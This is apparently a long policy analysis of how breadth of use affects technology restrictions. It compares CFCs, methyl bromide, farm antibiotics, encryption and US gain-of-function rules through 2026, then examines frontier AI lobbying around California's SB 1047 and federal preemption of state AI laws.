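The COVID-19 pandemic turned a dispute among specialists into a political one. Many Republicans came to believe that the virus had escaped from the Wuhan institute, and campaign groups such as Biosafety Now, founded by scientists, began pressing for much tighter controls. The evidence about the virus's origin remains inconclusive.

In March 2023 the biosecurity advisory board proposed widening the framework. Reviewers would consider experiments on any pathogen, even a fairly mild one, if the result might be moderately transmissible or harmful. The proposal would also have ended the blanket exclusions for disease surveillance and vaccine development. More than 150 virologists had already signed a commentary warning that heavier regulation could hold back work against future pandemics.

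The White House adopted a narrower version in May 2024. It divided the research into two categories:

- Category 1 covered listed pathogens and toxins and particular kinds of experiment. Universities and funding agencies would oversee it.
- Category 2 covered enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential, and went to the department for review.

Researchers in either category would need NIH to approve a risk plan before they started or continued their work. The rule also banned federal funding for such research in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025).

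The rule was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it.

### The suspensions of 2025

The executive order told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. It covered any infectious agent or toxin and listed seven outcomes that could make an experiment dangerous. It also called for a strategy on research done without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

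On 18 June, NIH told grant holders to review their projects and report by 30 June any that might qualify as dangerous gain-of-function research, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). NIH's infectious disease institute listed possible cases, then cut the list to those it judged to be really dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered the institute to pause every project on the full list. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that the staff had acted "inappropriately" in making that assessment.

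As a result, about 40 projects were suspended, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's Chinese report on the dispute, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics replied that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a pandemic. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and drug resistance is one of the main obstacles to controlling it. Researchers therefore often study resistant bacteria, and resistance to treatment was one of the seven outcomes. NIH also stopped some antibody research that did not deal with pathogens directly.

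The 2014 pause had stopped 21 projects on three kinds of virus, and this one stopped about twice as many. The larger change was that tuberculosis researchers, who had no part in the ferret experiments, also lost money, which gave them the same reason as Fouchier and Kawaoka to oppose the rules.

### The policy of July 2026

The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, which would have been early September 2025. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the date 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. Federal agencies may not fund research on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes, if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences":

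1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms;
2. disrupting a useful immune response or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or other treatments, or helping it to avoid detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
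7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, such as the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic.

Mirror organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and some scientists fear that immune systems could not recognise them. Nobody has made one, so a ban would take nothing away from current users, but researchers are divided over whether it is premature.

The policy also creates a category of "potential" dangerous research, which could potentially lead to one of the outcomes. An agency may fund this work only after a new independent board has reviewed it to make sure that it is not actually dangerous gain-of-function research. The changes since 2012 look like this:

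| Rule | What it covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, 2012 | H5N1 altered to spread more easily among mammals | Researchers stopped for a year |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | 21 projects stopped, 10 later exempted |
| Framework, 2017 | Enhanced pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness | Four projects referred |
| Rule of May 2024 | Listed agents, and enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential | Replaced before it took effect |
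| Executive order, 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin, with seven outcomes | About 40 projects suspended |
| Policy of July 2026 | Any biological agent, with seven outcomes | Funding ban, plus review of "potential" cases |

The policy's broad definition of a biological agent covers any microorganism that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment, including a mould that attacks wheat as well as a flu virus. UCLA (2026) warned its researchers that the policy applies to every biological agent used in life sciences research. The policy could also affect plant scientists, because "significant negative societal consequences" can include trade losses in a farm commodity.

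Whether the policy covers a project then depends on how officials read the consequences clause. Suppose a laboratory wants to study how a bacterium becomes resistant to a drug, which clearly involves the third outcome. The government cannot fund the work if reviewers think that any escape of a resistant strain could have serious consequences, but the policy does not cover it if they think doctors would easily contain the strain. The policy distinguishes a "substantial risk" of an outcome from a "non-trivial likelihood" of one but puts no number on either. A footnote adds that officials should weigh the benefits for medicines against the possible harm, without explaining how.

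### New opponents and dissatisfied supporters

Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, defended the policy in *The Wall Street Journal*. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports his three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical enterprise must assess its risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must be accountable for high-risk work. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, promised "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* to replace several complex and subjective ones.

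Few scientists found the policy clear. Lipsitch told reporters that it was so uncertain in practice that it could turn out either too lax or too strict. His complaint matters more than most because he had wanted tighter rules since at least 2014. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, went further and said that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

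The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the field's main professional body, objected the day after the release. ASM (2026) supported strong oversight in principle, but called the definitions broad, the penalty high and the line between "dangerous" and "potential" research ambiguous. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

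The society exists mainly to publish journals and run conferences, so, like the medical association in Olson's example, it already had members and staff when it needed to lobby. The wider definition gave far more members a reason to care, because even a bacteriologist with no interest in pandemic flu now has to certify that a project is not dangerous. But the society still represents researchers, and no large industry has joined it.

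Supporters of a ban are in a stronger position in Congress than they were in 2014. GAO lists a Senate bill from February 2025 that would deny federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function work, and two bills from March that would set up an independent board to approve high-risk research. The administration was able to restrict its own grants without any of these bills.

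### What the policy leaves out

The policy has four main carve-outs, and they differ a good deal in how much they protect.

The government states that the policy does not prohibit developing "essential medical products" and countermeasures against bioterrorism and biological weapons. The scope of this exemption is unclear because officials have not said which products are essential or who decides. The wording is also odd for a policy about pandemics, since it mentions deliberate attacks but not natural outbreaks. The exemption probably covers a company that develops an approved vaccine but may not cover a university that does the early research behind one.

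The ban also exempts purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a researcher proposes to make a designed agent in a laboratory. Regulators can separate these two uses fairly easily, but the exemption leaves open whether a design could be dangerous in itself. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence.

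Agency heads can request expedited review, asking the board to decide within 30 days instead of the usual target of 90, if the likely benefits exceed the risks and the research either responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. Even then, the text does not let the board approve research that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function. In 2014, by contrast, an agency head could exempt urgent work from the pause.

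The largest gap is private money. The administration acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop all such research, and has asked a working group to explore one. Meanwhile the effect depends on where the research takes place:

- A university with federal life sciences grants must check all its research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report privately funded cases to its main federal funder once a year.
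- A company with no federal funding is "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and may lose its chance of future grants and contracts if it does not.

A company that never wants federal money can therefore ignore the policy. This would be a serious weakness if companies did much of the research, but most of it has been academic and publicly funded. A long ban could change that by giving laboratories a reason to look for private or foreign backers.

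### Attestations, audits and penalties

Enforcement starts with the lead researcher, who must attest in writing before applying for a grant whether the project is dangerous or potentially dangerous. An official at the university certifies the application, and a university committee of at least five experts weighs the risks and benefits of any project that may fall into either category. If the work turns out to be dangerous, the researcher must stop it and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

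Each year, the new board may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which a researcher declares that the rules do not apply. If it audited the full 25%, a laboratory that filed four in a year would have about a 68% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75⁴), but the board could also audit almost none. The audits address the main weakness of the 2017 framework, which gave outsiders no regular way to check the projects that NIH had decided not to refer.

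A researcher who makes a false attestation, or fails to recognise and report dangerous work, can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may treat a researcher's violation as the university's own. Agencies must also state in their grants that compliance is "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, under which the government can sue for up to three times its losses.

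These penalties will probably widen the definition further in practice. A university that flags a harmless project loses some months and pays for the paperwork, but one that fails to flag a dangerous project could lose all its federal life sciences funding. Where the rule is unclear, cautious lawyers will advise flagging anything doubtful, and some researchers will avoid the subject altogether. Fraud is harder to prevent, because an auditor who reads an application cannot see what happens in the laboratory afterwards.

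The government can find gain-of-function researchers more easily than regulators could find the many scattered users of CFC-12 or encryption, because the researchers apply to it for money. Most academic laboratories cannot easily replace a federal grant, so they have good reason to obey even a rule they consider badly written.

### Deadlines and guidance since November 2026

Published summaries disagree about when the policy takes effect, mainly because some count from the date on the document and others from its release. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biology societies, counts from the release. The policy itself counts from "issuance" and is dated 20 July, so the earlier dates below are the better reading.

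| Task | Days allowed | From 20 July | From 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the review board | 90 | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance and officials list foreign entities of concern | 120 | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Universities set up committees and agencies change grant terms | 180 | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

The text also gives agencies conflicting deadlines for issuing guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 in its section on implementation. The shorter deadline is more specific, since it refers to guidance for research institutions, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) treats it as NIH's own. An agency that missed it could still cite the longer one.

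NIH appears to have missed the deadline. On 24 November, a week after it passed, the tracker of new rules in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* still listed the policy among future changes and showed no NIH guidance on how to apply it. NIH has said that the suspended projects will stay paused until both the guidance and the review board are in place. By late November, the tuberculosis researchers who lost their funding in mid-2025 had probably waited about 17 months without learning whether their work counted as dangerous under the new definition.

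Work on other biosafety rules has continued in the meantime. In August NIH published a draft policy that would extend its laboratory safety rules from genetically engineered material to all biohazards, while cutting paperwork for low-risk work. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH has not issued a final version. On 13 November it issued guidance for a separate national policy on synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen. By 13 July 2027, grant holders must be buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the policy's screening rules. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* notes that this policy, too, covers only federally funded science, and argues that Congress should extend it to everyone else.

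## What the four cases show about breadth

CFCs had a very wide range of uses, and governments still removed nearly all of them. This fits poorly with the many-opponents prediction, that more uses mean more resistance. Strong encryption also had uses in almost every industry, but the American government gave up most of its controls on it. That outcome is hard to square with the thin-cost prediction, that wide use leaves each user with too little at stake to fight. Outcomes for the narrower technologies differ just as much.

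The seven cases below cover all four technologies, with separate rows where the rules differed by place or period. Methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, has its own row because the ozone treaty gave its users looser exemptions than it gave CFC users.

| Case | User sectors | Producers | Stake per user | Substitutes | Separable uses | Form of carve-out | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Many, including sprays, cooling, foam and electronics | A few chemical companies | Small for new products, large for owners of old equipment | Good ones within a few years for most uses | Mostly, by product | Essential uses, with regular reapplication; ten-year delay for poorer countries | High, apart from smuggling in the 1990s and illegal CFC-11 after 2012 |
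| Methyl bromide | Two: farming, and storage and shipping | A few chemical companies | Large for some growers | Disputed, and worse on some farms | Yes, by crop and region | Critical uses, with regular reapplication; quarantine, with no limit | Legal use went on long after the deadline |
| Farm antibiotics, US | One | 26 drug companies | Small per animal, larger on crowded farms | Cleaner barns, later weaning, vaccines | No | Disease prevention, often with no time limit | Every company changed its labels; nobody knows how farms use the drugs |
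| Farm antibiotics, EU | One | Several drug companies | About €1 per pig in Denmark | As in the US | Partly, where governments track prescriptions | Prevention in exceptional cases; group treatment after a diagnosis | Sales fell, but vary widely by country |
| Encryption, 1990s | Banks, then most of commerce | Many software firms, a few of them dominant | Whole sales for software firms, security for customers | Key recovery, which few customers wanted | No | Favoured industries, then all retail products | Large firms obeyed; free software spread anyway |
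| Encryption since 2015 | Nearly all | A few large companies, plus free apps | Large if a messaging app closes, small for an optional setting | Versions open to scanning or access, which experts call less secure | No | Feasibility condition in Britain; no duty to decrypt in the EU's draft law | Apple withdrew a feature in Britain; Ofcom had ordered no scanning two years after the Act |
| Gain-of-function research | One, then much of microbiology after 2025 | None apart from the researchers | Often a whole project | Partial | Only as well as the definition allows | Urgent work in 2014; private money and computer-only work in 2026 | Strong reason to obey for anyone with a federal grant; few referrals before 2025 |

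The availability of substitutes comes closest to explaining which restrictions worked. Most CFC users could switch to alternatives, while customers never accepted key recovery in place of ordinary encryption. Substitutes explain the farm antibiotics case less well, because American and European farmers had the same alternatives but faced very different rules.

The number of producers seems to matter more for compliance than for whether a rule passes. Regulators could check chemical plants and drug labels, but they could not watch every repair shop, barn or copy of a free program. Compliance also depends on whether users must regularly reapply for exemptions. American exemptions for methyl bromide fell almost to zero under annual review. The feedstock exemption, which nobody has to renew, covered about 2.2 million tonnes of chemicals controlled by the ozone treaty in 2024, according to a report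 on countries' data by UNEP, the UN's environment agency.

Almost any two rows differ in several columns, so a reader could use them to support most explanations. Pairs that share most of their features make a better test.

### CFCs and methyl bromide

CFCs and methyl bromide were restricted under the same treaty and made by a handful of companies, and the United States was a major user of each. CFCs had far more uses but were phased out sooner. Rich countries first agreed to limit CFCs in 1987 and ended production for nearly all uses nine years later. They first agreed to limit methyl bromide in 1992, and the last American exemption covered 2016, 24 years later. Canada still had permission for a critical use of methyl bromide in 2025, according to a treaty decision from UNEP, and has promised not to request an exemption for 2026.

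This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that broad use creates many opponents of a restriction. It fits much better with the prediction that broad use spreads the cost thinly, since a few growers each had a good deal to lose while most CFC users had little.

Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, draws on Edward Parson's history of the ozone treaty to describe the stakes almost the other way round. Gareau says they were high for CFCs because refrigeration and electronics depended on them, whereas strawberries and tomatoes mattered little to the world economy. Both descriptions can be right, because a chemical's value to the whole world is different from what each user would lose without it. Losing CFCs overnight would have cost the world an enormous amount, but replacing them added little to the cost of one refrigerator. Some growers stood to lose a lot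 without methyl bromide, even though it was worth little to the world, and people lobby over their own losses.

Another difference, besides the growers' stakes, was that only the CFC makers had replacements to sell, which affected the treaty's expert committees as well as the lobbying. In 1989 the organisers kept CFC producers off the committees because they expected obstruction, but they met none once they let the producers in. The makers of methyl bromide did later obstruct the committees.

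The political mood had changed too. Governments agreed to limit CFCs soon after the discovery of the ozone hole. They developed the methyl bromide rules in the mid-1990s, when some members of Congress held hearings to attack ozone science and introduced bills to weaken the controls. But most of that backlash had faded by 1996, a year before governments set the 2005 deadline and the critical-use test, so it cannot alone explain the long run of exemptions.

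Some of what looks like an effect of the growers' stakes may instead be an effect of farmers' power in Congress. The United States held almost half of the world's methyl bromide exemptions in 2005 and more than 90% by 2009, although growers elsewhere raised the same crops. American regulators also moved more slowly than European ones on farm antibiotics.

Halons, the chemicals in fire extinguishers, show that a user's stake can fall even without a good substitute. The treaty's halon committee at first supported only a 60% cut, because no alternative worked as well. Yet rich countries ended production by the end of 1993, before chemical substitutes were fully on the market. Only a small fraction of the halon bought ever put out a fire, so users could cut waste and draw on large existing stocks. Growers were less able to do this because they needed fresh gas before each planting.

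Methyl bromide fared better than CFCs against restriction, despite its narrower use. We cannot tell from these two chemicals how much of the difference came from the growers' stakes and how much from producers having nothing else to sell.

### American and European farms

Farmers in the EU and the United States used antibiotics for the same four purposes, so breadth of use cannot explain why the EU banned growth promoters sooner and more completely. Institutional differences are the more likely cause, especially in the 1970s, when one committee chairman had an effective veto over the FDA.

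Among other differences, European shoppers complained earlier, and Sweden wanted other EU members to copy its ban. The EU might have acted more slowly without this pressure, even with the same institutions.

Comparisons within each region are more informative because the law stays the same. In 2024, antibiotic sales per kilogram of livestock were about 60 times as high in the top-selling EU country as in the lowest. Some of that gap reflects which animals each country raises, but national policy mattered too, since Dutch use fell sharply only after the government set compulsory targets. Under American rules, sales have fallen much further for chickens than for pigs, mainly because restaurants could pressure the few companies that control chicken production.

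The two kinds of comparison suggest different causes. Political institutions best explain whether a ban passed, while monitoring and industry structure better explain how far use fell. Breadth hardly varies in these cases, so neither comparison shows much about its effect, except that a technology backed by a single industry may or may not end up restricted.

### Gain-of-function research under two definitions

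In the gain-of-function case, the country and the main funder stayed the same while the definition of the restricted research widened. The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus, but the 2026 policy covers any biological agent, which gave many researchers outside the earlier dispute a reason to object.

Because more people had something to lose, more people objected, as the many-opponents prediction implies, but they did not stop the policy. Most of them depended on grants from the government they were trying to persuade, and they had no large industry to help them.

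Virologists also resisted the broader definition that government advisers proposed in 2023, and the White House adopted a narrower one. The next administration went much further despite similar objections. The change of administration probably mattered more than the number of opponents, and many Republicans' belief that COVID-19 came from a laboratory had given restriction a political base that it lacked in 2014. Some scientists may object mainly to the new policy's heavier penalties and vaguer wording.

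*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes a similar contrast in genetic engineering. In the 1970s a fairly small community of researchers paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on rules for resuming the experiments.

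Agreement was much harder to reach after a Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had helped to create babies from edited embryos. Some researchers called for a global moratorium on such editing, but many leading colleagues disagreed. By then more people had a stake, commercial interests were larger, and the argument was about ethics as well as safety. The larger group probably made agreement harder, but Vermeer attributes much of the difficulty to the ethical questions, which are harder to settle than technical ones.

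### What wider surveys of restraint found

Other researchers have used different cases to study when societies hold back from a technology. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas surveyed technologies that governments or companies delayed, abandoned or never built. An early version of the list had about 160 candidates, many of which Maas said still needed investigation. For example, states have begun or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas concluded that restraint is more common than people expect, though far from reliable.

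The count includes abandonment for almost any reason. Some projects cost too much or ended because of rivalry between officials, and English inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test. It collects only cases in which somebody gave up substantial value because of harm that would fall on others. These cases are more relevant to restriction, since a government learns little about passing a ban from a project that ran out of money.

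Maas names three features that helped a single country or institution hold back: a long development with no profitable uses along the way, one institution in charge, and public dislike. To Maas, all three seem weaker for AI. The first is close to having no breadth of use. Many of the abandoned projects, such as nuclear-powered aircraft and radiological weapons, had one likely customer, the state, so nobody had built a business on them. These projects suggest that a technology is easiest to stop before it has users, but they don't show what happens once it has some.

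Nuclear power did have users. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* includes it as one of three case studies and reports that American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold, although replacing coal with nuclear power could save the country tens of billions of dollars a year. A saving of $30 billion would be roughly $230 for each of about 130 million households. Households had another source of electricity and little reason to campaign for nuclear power, which fits the thin-cost prediction.

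The other two cases are geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Both would have had very large benefits, but it was unclear who could have collected them. AI Impacts treats this as the main reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, since perhaps nobody was very tempted. The same doubt applies to CFCs, which were a very small part of DuPont's revenue.

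The studies agree that restriction works better when governments can control something physical, but they differ about the role of norms. Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four traits: the risks, military as well as civilian use, the cost of entering the field, and whether governments could control some physical part of the technology. Only encryption had no physical part to control, and Vermeer treats it as a warning. CFCs fit this finding well because governments could count what chemical plants produced.

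Vermeer gives shared norms more weight than the ozone cases support. DuPont decided to give up CFCs before most of its customers were willing to, so the phase-out began without agreement among the people it affected. Norms do explain the early history of encryption. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency tried and failed to stop government funding of cryptography research. It then opened talks with academics, and the two sides agreed on limited security reviews. The agreement worked among a few institutions but broke down as banks, online shops and health care came to need encryption and companies felt shut out of decisions. This breakdown is some of the best support for the many-opponents prediction, although Vermeer blames the exclusion of companies more than their number.

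Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, draws a rule of thumb from a broader set of bans, which is that bans can work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. CFCs needed such facilities but were in wide demand, since almost everyone wanted refrigerators. Methyl bromide lingered despite having few users, so how badly people want a technology may matter more than how many of them do. In one of Sandberg's examples, a single point of enforcement made up for a large number of users. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. The law did not ban online gambling, and some people got round it, but it kept a large American market from developing.

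### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Each of these samples is biased. Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed arms treaties much better than projects that nobody built, and so underestimate how often restraint happens. The AI Impacts sample has the opposite bias, because AI Impacts looks for successes. Even if strong norms were present in all three of its cases, they may also have been present in many cases where people went ahead. The Soviet Union, for instance, signed the treaty against biological weapons but continued to develop them.

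AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* partly corrects for this by noting that most technologies are never banned, and that most of the evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years. Vermeer chose four technologies partly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, so the sample reflects what those people found persuasive. Researchers can also draw opposite lessons from the same famous case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies that discuss the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Researchers cite it as a warning, and also as proof that radical ideas can briefly become politically possible.

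Adding more cases would help with some of this. *No True Scotland*, Maas's essay on historical evidence, argues that researchers should include surprising cases, even from remote or premodern societies, and weigh them afterwards, because strict entry rules make it easy to discard whatever contradicts a theory. This is sensible advice for finding out what is possible, but it would help less with the question of breadth, because an ancient society without regulators, lobbyists or trade associations cannot show how such groups respond to a technology with many users.

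Judging stakes after the fact, by how hard growers lobbied, makes it circular to say that they lobbied because their stakes were high. More cases would not solve this problem, so an independent estimate of the stakes is better. For methyl bromide, Gareau cites a 2005 study by Norman, which found that strawberry growers would ultimately bear only a fraction of the costs claimed in the American government's application. If so, the growers fought over feared losses or market share at least as much as over what the ban would really have cost them.

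### When weak rules create the breadth

Breadth can also result from how governments treated a technology earlier. Encryption spread to billions of people partly because the United States dropped its export limits in 2000. So when a narrow technology is restricted and a broad one is not, the restrictions may explain the difference in breadth, rather than the other way round. According to Sandberg, this can happen when no strong interest groups push for a ban, because the technology then develops until it is hard to stop.

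Early limits can keep a technology's use narrow in the same way. Like most new technologies, nuclear reactors at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. After about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned less and costs stayed high. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say the method has not been shown to be safe, but that evidence is missing partly because opponents stopped the experiments.

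Regulators' incentives strengthen both effects. AI Impacts observes that officials take the blame when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, which makes them cautious about anything that needs permission first. The incentives worked the other way for farm antibiotics, which were already in use. The FDA could avoid a fight by leaving them alone, and did so for decades.

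CFCs are the best case for judging whether wide use by itself prevents restriction. They spread for more than forty years before anyone suspected that they harmed the ozone layer, so their wide use did not result from a failed attempt to restrict them. Encryption deserves less weight on this question because its widest use came after the main restrictions had failed.

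## Frontier AI: who opposes restriction and who supports it

Like CFCs, frontier AI came into wide use before any government had tried hard to restrict it. Its breadth of use is close to encryption's, and it has about as few producers as CFCs had. The many-opponents prediction implies that its users will defend it. In the American disputes since 2024, however, developers, investors and trade associations have been its main defenders, and many users have wanted tighter rules.

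### A billion users and a handful of developers

More than a billion people use AI. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. In a McKinsey survey that year, 88% of organisations reported using AI in at least one business function, although most were not yet using it throughout the organisation. The same models write software, summarise medical notes, draft contracts and answer customers' questions.

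*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, puts American AI market revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, at more than $100 billion already in 2026. If a billion users split $100 billion equally, each would pay $100 a year, but many people pay nothing, while a large software company may spend millions.

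Most proposed rules would add little to these users' costs, because the rules would make developers test their models, publish safety plans or submit to audits. If AI makes up 1% of a law firm's costs and new rules raise its price by 10%, the firm's costs rise by 1% × (1.1 − 1), or 0.1%, by the cost formula in the first section. A pause on more advanced models, which Senator Bernie Sanders wants, could hurt users much more, because they would lose improvements whose value nobody can yet estimate and would have no substitute.

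The producers have far more at stake. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns. According to the Campaign Legal Center, OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. A rule that cut the value of a trillion-dollar company by 1% would cost its owners $10 billion, forty times the stake at which Kang estimates it is worthwhile for a company to lobby alone.

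### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in 2024, was the first full test of these interests. The final bill covered only models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The first figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. Probably no model on sale at the time had crossed it.

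Developers above the threshold would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut down the models they controlled. They would have sent their plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill addressed extreme harms, such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack that does at least $500 million of damage.

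The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group, led the campaign for the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, as did Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 120 Hollywood figures urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

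OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator, which organised a letter from start-ups. The opponents also included CCIA, the trade association that had fought key escrow, and several California Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry and notes that the bill would in effect have set a national standard, since no federal law existed.

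Wiener accepted many amendments during the spring and summer:

| Objection | Change |
|---|---|
| Universities and start-ups could not afford to comply | The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train |
| People who adapt somebody else's model would become responsible for it | They became responsible only if they spent more than $10 million on the extra training |
| Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot shut down other people's copies | The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control |
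| Prosecutors could punish developers for mistakes in paperwork, or sue before anything went wrong | The bill dropped criminal penalties for false statements and limited most lawsuits to actual harm or an imminent threat |
| A new state agency would have too much power | A smaller Board of Frontier Models replaced it |

The bill also provided for a public computing cluster that university researchers and start-ups could use.

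These changes persuaded one producer, Anthropic, which had asked for amendments in July and told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Start-up advocates still opposed the bill, although its cost floor excluded nearly every start-up. Start-ups had an indirect stake because many of them, like many university laboratories, build on open-weight models that Meta and others give away. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that developers who feared liability would stop publishing these models.

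That was the opponents' best argument about users, and the amendments addressed only part of it. A company would not have had to shut down copies it no longer controlled, but it would still have had to take reasonable care before releasing a model. Because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, a careful developer might well have withheld a dangerous one. Supporters saw this as the purpose of the bill, but opponents doubted that anyone could judge the danger in advance and expected developers to withhold harmless models too.

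The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 16, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### The veto and the argument from breadth

In a message from the California Governor's Office (2024) explaining his veto of SB 1047, Newsom began by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The bill's sponsors used the same figure that day to argue against the veto. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), they called it a setback for responsible AI development around the world because so many of the leading companies are in one state.

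Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of by how people use them. He warned that it could give the public a "false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. Michigan Public (2024) also reports his concern that strict rules could burden the state's leading companies while they compete globally. He complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them.

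This last complaint rests on breadth of use. A general-purpose model does thousands of harmless things, so a rule about the model seems to affect all of them. The argument could work even if users did not lobby. But the bill's duties concerned developers' precautions against catastrophe, and someone asking a chatbot for a recipe would have noticed no difference. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied that the bill mostly just required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

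Newsom's point about small models is harder to dismiss, since size is only a rough guide to danger. But it was a better reason to add rules for small models than to leave the largest ones without any. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on disclosure.

### The attempt to block state laws

The industry next tried to stop states from passing such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged senators to keep the provision, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported it. They argued that a company cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules for one product, and that the confusion would help China.

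The makers of HFC refrigerants had also wanted one national rule, but they wanted it to impose a restriction. The 2025 provision would have removed state AI rules without replacing them with a federal one. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties objected. So did unions, child-safety groups and people in the music business, who wanted to keep state laws against AI imitations of singers' voices.

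Senator Ted Cruz, the provision's main sponsor in the Senate, tried to divide these opponents with exemptions. He and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to shorten the block to five years and to exempt state laws on children's safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety advocates rejected the deal, and Blackburn withdrew from it within about a day. Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to delete the provision.

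Senators disliked the idea less than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete it once the deal had collapsed, and many of his colleagues probably did not want to be on record supporting a losing cause. Republicans were trying again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered attaching the block to the annual defence bill but failed to get it in.

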